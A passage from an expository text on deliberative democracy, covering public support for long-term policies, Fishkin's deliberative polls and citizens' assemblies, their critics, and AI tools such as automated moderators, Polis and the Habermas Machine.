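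The two explanations call for different remedies. In the earlier example, suppose a guarantee cuts the yearly chance that a government abandons the policy from 9 to 2 percent. The doubtful voter now values the benefit at 82 instead of 39 and approves the policy. The impatient voter already believed the benefit would come, so he still values it at 29. To win him over, the government would have to bring the benefit forward, postpone the cost or raise the benefit above 140.

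Some guarantees do seem to raise support. Jacobs and Matthews (2015), in *Why citizens don’t like paying for public goods*, asked Americans about a higher petrol tax to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers, rather than Congress, would manage the work. Among conservatives, naming local governments instead of Congress doubled support. In further experiments, people were more willing to pay for various public goods if the money went into a separate fund for that purpose. Handing budget decisions to unelected, nonpartisan officials did little to raise support.

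People's greater trust in local government is a problem for large democracies, because local governments can repair roads, but pensions and climate change require the larger governments that people trust less. This is another form of Dahl's trade-off between small and large units.

### Early costs that people accept

People will often wait if the benefit is large enough. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, asked 2,405 people in Britain to choose between policies that would save lives after different delays, up to 100 years. They preferred quicker results, but much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the distant future to saving 500 within their own lifetimes. Their support did not drop sharply for benefits that would come after their own deaths.

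Barnfield thinks this points to doubt about long-term promises. The result counts against selfishness as the explanation, but people might simply care less about later generations. It was also easy to choose generously, because the policies cost the country millions of pounds without any stated cost to the person choosing.

Recent work on climate policy also finds that trust matters. Clerici, Trantidis and colleagues (2026), in *Why citizens support (or resist) climate policy*, asked 2,000 Italians to judge policies that differed in several ways, including who proposed them and when they would start. People preferred immediate action to delay, although starting sooner usually means paying sooner. They thought policies with clear timetables, whether immediate or gradual, were fairer than those with uncertain ones. They also trusted the European Union more than Italy's national or regional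 governments to propose policies. Bäckström (2025), in *Trust more important than cost in climate policy*, reports a wider European study that found trust mattered more than cost.

Impatience may still play some part. *Effort and time costs influence motivational asymmetries in self-benefitting vs pro-environmental decisions* reports that people who were less willing to wait for environmental benefits than for benefits to themselves gave less support to costly climate policies. The link was weak (rank correlation 0.13).

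The urgency of the problem also matters. In *Survival First*, Tanaka and Akaishi (2026) found that residents of Yokohama, where heatstroke emergencies rose from 661 in the summer of 2016 to 1,727 in 2025, put immediate protection ahead of long-term measures such as planting trees. But residents who cared more about the urgent measures were not detectably more willing to pay a new tax. Tanaka and Akaishi suggest that residents may see emergency care as something the city already owes them. In *Exploring citizens’ preferences for the temporal effectiveness of urban nature-based solutions*, people who had to choose between quick benefits and larger ones leaned towards the long-term projects.

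Voters have also approved spending on flood protection. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64 percent of Californians voted for Proposition 1E, which authorised $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. As Healy and Malhotra note, it won 67 percent in Los Angeles County, although most of the money would go elsewhere. The ballot argument for it mentioned Katrina, which let voters picture a distant risk as a recent event. Borrowing also made the measure easier to accept, because taxpayers repay bonds over many years.

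A disaster may not affect public opinion for long. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern, though the second survey counted only first choices.

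## 1994 to 2026: deliberation by small samples and with AI moderators

Judging a flood wall properly takes hours that most voters will never spend on it. One way round this is to have a few hundred people study the question instead. If organisers choose them at random, their views after days of study should be close to what the whole public would think if it had studied too. In 1994 the American political scientist James Fishkin tried this in Manchester, England, with about 300 people who spent a weekend discussing crime. In a *deliberative poll*, as he called it, researchers survey a random sample, brief its members, have them discuss the issue in small groups, and then survey them again.

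A small body also gives each member more reason to think. In the earlier example, two hours of study were worth 28 cents to one voter among 100 million. If 526 people decided the same question by vote, the study would be worth about $120 to each of them. Most deliberative polls only advise, so their members have less influence than those 526 voters would. But they have to discuss their reasons with a dozen strangers, which probably makes careless thinking more embarrassing than it is in a polling booth.

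### Fishkin's trilemma

Fishkin thinks a democracy should aim for mass participation, deliberation, and political equality, meaning that everyone's views count the same. His *trilemma* is that a realistic institution can achieve any two of these but not all three.

A referendum gives equality and mass participation, but most people vote after little study. A random sample gives equality, since everyone has the same chance of being chosen, and deliberation, but nearly everyone is left out. Open public meetings let anyone come and argue, but those who come tend to have spare time, confidence or a grievance.

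The trilemma is a generalisation about costs and motives, not a theorem. In 2004 Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a national "Deliberation Day", on which Americans would meet in small groups a few weeks before an election. If attendance were voluntary, people keen to take part would be overrepresented. If it were compulsory, the government could make people attend but could not make them weigh the arguments.

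### America in One Room

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how Fishkin and others brought 526 registered voters from all over the United States to a resort near Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee checked a booklet of arguments for and against 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed the voters before they saw the booklet.

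In Dallas, the voters joined randomly assigned groups of about 13. Moderators took each group through the arguments without revealing their own views. The groups agreed on questions, and panels of rival experts answered them in front of everybody. Nobody voted in public or tried to reach a joint decision. At the end, each person answered the original questions again in private. A control group of 844 people answered them at about the same times, without the booklet or the discussions.

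Dahl's arithmetic applied even in the small groups. If they spent one 90-minute session on each of the five subjects, they had about ten minutes for each proposal, or 45 seconds per person.

The weekend cost about $3 million, according to The New York Times' *These 526 Voters Represent All of America* (2019). That is about $5,700 a person, and at that price the same weekend for 100 million voters would cost about $570 billion.

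The table gives each party's average support for some of the proposals, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

| Proposal | Democrats, before | Democrats, after | Republicans, before | Republicans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to stay | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.9 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
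| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade agreement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Twenty-six of the 47 proposals had sharply divided the parties. The parties' averages moved closer on 22 of these, and on 20 the change was clear when compared with the control group, whose views hardly moved. On immigration, Republicans moved a long way towards Democrats. On the economy, Democrats became less keen on several expensive proposals that Republicans already disliked, though on average they still favoured all of them except the newborns' bond. Democratic support for the bond fell from 62 to 21 percent after participants raised worries about the national debt.

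Democrats and Republicans also grew warmer toward each other. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35.

The booklet did not mention which politicians backed a proposal, so participants judged the newborns' bond without seeing the name of Cory Booker, then a Democratic presidential candidate, who had made it a centrepiece of his campaign. In Cohen's experiments, students who knew their party's position hardly responded to a policy's content. The Dallas results therefore show what people think of policies when nobody tells them which side to take, which was no longer the case once participants went home.

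People were also poor judges of whether they had been persuaded. The New York Times reporters asked participants whether the discussions had changed their minds, and most said no. One of them, a microbiologist from Nebraska who believed in free markets, said no on the first full day. By the last night he had come to support a public health insurance option because, he said, his group had explained it "in the way I think".

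### What lasted

By July 2020, ten months later, most of the change in policy views had disappeared. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a left-right score and found no clear lasting effect compared with the control group. In a later deliberative poll on election rules, Republican support for online voter registration rose from 30 to 48 percent but had fallen to 38 percent three months later.

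Fishkin and his co-authors reply that such a poll works as a recommendation, made while the arguments are fresh, and that it does not matter if the participants later forget them. This is a fair defence of the poll as advice, but it is less convincing as a case that deliberation makes better citizens, since the effect on opinions seems to need renewing before every election.

More surprisingly, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in voting intentions by 28 points among the deliberators in October 2020, compared with 4 points in the control group. The differences were largest among people whose policy views were slightly left of centre. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made participants more interested in politics. Deliberators followed the campaign more closely, were more likely to think their opinions worth hearing, and ten months later were more likely to know which party controlled each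 house of Congress. On this account, people who leaned slightly left learned which candidate was closer to their views.

The explanation is plausible, but a 24-point gap after one weekend calls for caution. The deliberators had agreed to fly to Texas, while the control group had only agreed to answer questions. Fishkin and his co-authors found the two groups similar in their attitudes to people who disagreed with them and on five of seven questions of general political knowledge, but the groups may still have differed in ways that the survey missed. Some people also didn't answer the follow-up survey, which had responses from 463 deliberators and 710 members of the control group, according to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room*.

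### People outside the room

The philosopher Cristina Lafont asks why anyone who did not take part should accept the result. If discussion changed the sample's opinions, many outsiders will still hold the opinions that the sample gave up. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, answers that the result shows what outsiders would think under better conditions, and that news coverage can pass on the reasons. Oregon offers one of the best tests of whether the reasons reach people.

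In 2010 Oregon began its Citizens' Initiative Review, in which about two dozen randomly selected voters spent several days questioning both campaigns and independent experts about a ballot measure. They then wrote a one-page statement for the pamphlet the state sends to voters. In its first year, the panel opposed a measure for longer minimum sentences by 21 to 3, but the measure passed with about 57 percent of the vote. In an online experiment by the communication scholar John Gastil and his colleagues, voters who were shown the panel's statement were much less likely to support the measure than those who were not. The statement seems to have persuaded people who read it, but too few read it to change the result.

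Such a panel nearly meets Lupia and McCubbins's conditions for a trustworthy adviser. Its members have studied the measure, and because they are ordinary voters, they probably want much the same things as other voters. But a panel this small can differ from the public by chance. If the public would split 55 to 45 after studying a measure, a random panel of 25 would have a majority for the less popular side about 31 percent of the time. With 523 people, the number who finished the weekend in Dallas, this would happen about 1 percent of the time. If many voters followed the smaller panel, they would all share its error.

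Citizens' assemblies are larger and meet for longer, usually on a single big question, and some have led to referendums. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a judge voted in 2017 to allow abortion, with 64 percent in favour of allowing it for any reason. In the 2018 referendum, 66 percent of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. The similar figures don't show that voters followed the assembly, because opinion polls had already found wide support for change. The assembly may have mattered more to politicians, who had avoided the subject for years and could now point to a public body that had asked for a vote.

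Other assemblies' proposals have often failed in referendums. In British Columbia, an assembly of about 160 people recommended a new voting system almost unanimously. In 2005, 58 percent of voters supported it, just short of the 60 percent the government required. Only 39 percent supported it in a second referendum in 2009. Ontario's voters rejected their own assembly's proposal in 2007, with 37 percent in favour. In 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes that grew out of another assembly, although the government had altered the wording.

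An assembly can therefore put a question on the ballot, but other voters don't automatically learn what its members learned. Knowing only that an assembly supports a measure gives voters one more cue for how to vote, and those who have never heard of the assembly don't get even that.

### Too much to know

In *Deliberative Democracy and Political Ignorance* (2010), the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that deliberative democracy asks too much of citizens. Most theories of deliberation, he says, require people to know the likely effects of each policy and to understand enough moral philosophy to judge which arguments are legitimate. Most voters know far less than that. In May 2009, when Congress was debating "cap and trade", a system for limiting carbon emissions, only 24 percent of Americans knew that it concerned the environment.

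Organised discussion can inform people about a few issues, but Somin points out that the American federal government alone has 15 cabinet departments and 56 independent agencies and corporations. Citizens would have to deliberate full time to keep up with more than a handful of subjects. He also expects politicians to bias the process by choosing the agenda, the experts and the options.

The objection is strong if every citizen is expected to deliberate about everything, but weaker if a separate sample considers each question, because no member then needs to know about more than one subject. Cost does not rule out separate samples either. Deliberative polls on all fourteen of California's propositions in 2026, at $3 million each, would have cost $42 million, about 4 percent of what the campaigns spent.

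Somin's worry about manipulation is harder to answer. More than 90 percent of participants in Dallas strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence them, but they could not have noticed an argument that the booklet left out. Interest groups had little reason to fight over a booklet for an advisory poll, but they would have strong reason to do so if the sample's decision became law.

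### Groups that move to extremes

Another legal scholar, Cass Sunstein, warned that discussion often makes people more extreme. He called this the "law of group polarisation" and gave two causes. The first is that a group that already leans one way hears mostly arguments for that side. Suppose five neighbours each know three arguments for the bus tax that the others don't, and all know the same one against it. After they talk, each knows fifteen arguments for the tax and still only one against. The second cause is that people want their neighbours' approval, so they shift towards whatever view seems popular.

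In 2005 Sunstein and two colleagues tested this in Colorado. They held separate discussions for residents of Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal on climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions, and the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative.

A deliberative poll works against both causes by mixing people at random, supplying arguments for each side and keeping the final answers private. The results from Dallas suggest that this is enough. Even people who had started at 0 or 10 moved inward on all 26 divisive proposals. People at the end of a scale can only move inward, but these participants moved significantly more than similar people in the control group. Sunstein's and Fishkin's findings are compatible, because Sunstein's groups were made up of like-minded people and Fishkin's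 were mixed. However, most political talk outside such events is between people who already agree.

Groups are only mixed if all kinds of people attend. Many people invited to Dallas at first thought the free trip was a scam, and NORC's staff phoned some invitees up to four times. Even so, only 10 percent of the group had not attended college, compared with 27 percent of registered voters. Researchers can give the answers of underrepresented people more weight in the final figures, but this doesn't add the missing people's experience to the discussion. An average group of 13 had one person who had not been to college instead of three or four.

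### Better judges than advocates

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Melissa Schwartzberg and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier have given a psychological reason to expect discussion to work. They accept that people reason badly alone, because they tend to find reasons that suit them and stop at the first that sounds good enough. But people are more demanding when somebody else offers a reason, because they do not want to be misled. If so, a group whose members disagree can share the work, with each member arguing for their own view and checking everyone else's.

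Results from a well-known puzzle support this. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back? Most people choose E and 4, but the answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. In a 1998 experiment by the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9 percent of students working alone solved it, compared with 75 percent of groups.

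In another experiment, Mercier and his colleagues gave people their own earlier arguments about reasoning problems and presented them as somebody else's. More than half of those who did not spot the trick rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to do so if it was bad.

These puzzles have answers that one person can demonstrate to the rest, and nobody has a stake in which answer is right. Taber and Lodge's students, who were judging arguments about gun control, spent their extra effort attacking the opposing side. People therefore seem to judge other people's arguments well when they want the right answer more than they want their side to win. Farrell, Mercier and Schwartzberg think that a group needs both disagreement and some common ground. Much of what the organisers did in Dallas, from the unlabelled proposals to the private questionnaires, was meant to create that common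 ground.

### Replacing the moderator

Online meetings remove the cost of flights and hotels, but each group still needs a moderator. If 100 million people met in groups of ten, they would need ten million moderators. Fishkin and others at Stanford University have developed a video platform with an automated moderator. It keeps a queue of speakers, limits each turn to 45 seconds, prompts people who have said nothing, and intervenes when someone is abusive. It also shows the group the arguments for and against each proposal and asks members whether they have covered them before moving on.

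In 2021, Fishkin and colleagues used the platform for a deliberative poll on climate and energy. A sample of 962 Americans met in 104 groups, and 661 others served as a control group. The deliberators' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. On many of these questions, Republican support rose from around 35 percent to 55 percent or more. Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power stations.

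A year later, before the 2022 congressional elections, deliberators' voting preferences seemed to follow their views on climate more closely than the control group's did. Deliberators who called climate the most important issue for their vote were 10 percent more likely than their counterparts in the control group to want a Democratic Congress, while those who gave it no importance were 23 percent less likely. The researchers found no such pattern for crime, which the groups had not discussed.

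Participants rated the platform at least as highly as participants in earlier events had rated human moderators. But different people took part in those events, and ratings can reflect how pleasant a meeting was. A proper test would randomly assign people to a human or an automated moderator for the same discussion and compare what they learned.

The automated moderator saves staff, travel and accommodation, but not the participants' time. In an hour, ten people with 45-second turns get six minutes each, the same as with a human moderator. If 100 million people attended for one eight-hour day, they would still spend 800 million hours in total.

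### Replacing the reader

Other tools go further and save people from having to read what everyone else thinks. On Polis, an open-source website, people write short statements and vote on whether they agree with other people's. The site then groups people who vote alike and shows which statements appeal to every group. People can't reply directly to each other, which prevents most quarrels. Taiwan's government used Polis in 2015 while deciding how to regulate Uber, and found that the company's supporters and opponents agreed on things such as proper insurance for passengers.

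Polis greatly reduces the time it takes to find out what others think. Reading 10,000 statements at ten seconds each would take nearly 28 hours, but someone who votes on 30 of them spends five minutes and can still see roughly where everybody stands. However, a vote conveys a person's conclusion without their reasons, and in the earlier examples of people combining secret digits, sharing only conclusions led them to the wrong answer.

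The *Habermas Machine*, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, also works with people's reasons. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that legitimate decisions come from reasoned discussion. Each of five people writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements the group might share. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses those predictions to simulate an election between the drafts. The members then read the leading drafts, rank them and criticise the winner, and the language model writes a revised version.

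More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the tests. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time over one that a human mediator wrote from the same opinions. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points, and the revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view.

A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The machine is also designed to produce statements that people will endorse, which may not be accurate. If all five members wrongly believe that welfare takes a quarter of the federal budget, they will prefer a statement that repeats the error to one that corrects it. The machine reads, summarises and drafts. The members still have to form an opinion, write it down and judge the result, but they never speak to one another,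 so nobody has to answer a stranger's question.

AI can also collect people's opinions. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) used an AI interviewer to talk with people for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work. It completed more than 90 interviews in two days. The system then predicted how strongly each person would support a policy and placed them on a map, where others could click on a person and listen to clips of the interview. In an experiment with 181 people, every participant faced decisions that went against their wishes. Those who explored the map found the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more, though they were not consistently more willing to engage with the people on it.

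This effect is useful because a democracy works only if people who lose a vote accept the result. It could also make a bad decision easier to accept. The experiment measured how people felt about the decisions, not whether the decisions were any better.

### Who will talk to a machine

Making deliberation easier to run helps only if people take part. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described deliberation tasks, such as summarising arguments or checking facts, to 1,850 Germans and randomly varied whether a human or an AI would do them (*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, 2025). People were less willing to join when an AI did the task, and expected the discussion to be worse. Willingness fell by about 0.15 standard deviations, which is small but about as large as the gap between people two points apart on the survey's scale of political interest.

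People did not mind AI fact-checking. They objected most to having an AI summarise, organise and combine arguments, which is what the Habermas Machine does and what many researchers consider AI's most promising use. People who saw AI as beneficial did not share this reluctance, so an AI-run assembly might attract a sample that matches the country in age and education but not in attitudes to technology.

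These people were judging a description. Those who used the Habermas Machine liked its statements, so experience may reduce the reluctance. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that people deciding whether to accept an invitation usually have only the description to go on.

In *Position*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland argue that AI should nevertheless help deliberation include more people. They think language models can prompt people to reflect, group thousands of comments and keep discussions civil, with computing as the only cost of adding each person. They cite an experiment by Enríquez in which a chatbot asked people to explain the arguments for their own positions and offered no information. Afterwards the participants' positions were less extreme, apparently because they had thought more about how others see the issue.

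But they argue that AI should make information easier to reach and leave the thinking to people, because the work of understanding others and revising one's beliefs "cannot be compressed" without losing what makes deliberation valuable. They acknowledge that the evidence so far comes from carefully designed settings, and they cite research in which language models' summaries underrepresented minority views. This is the same loss as in the layers of ten, where the minority's case vanished after a few rounds. If 300 of 10,000 people raise an objection and the summary has room for ten points, the objection may never reach anyone who could answer it.

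Enríquez and colleagues also consider liquid democracy, in which citizens can hand their votes to people they trust, who may pass them on again. This would save most people the trouble of attending as well as thinking. In the experiments they cite, however, delegation did worse than either having everyone vote or letting people abstain, partly because participants could not tell who would make a good delegate. Choosing a delegate also takes some of the same effort as deciding the question oneself.
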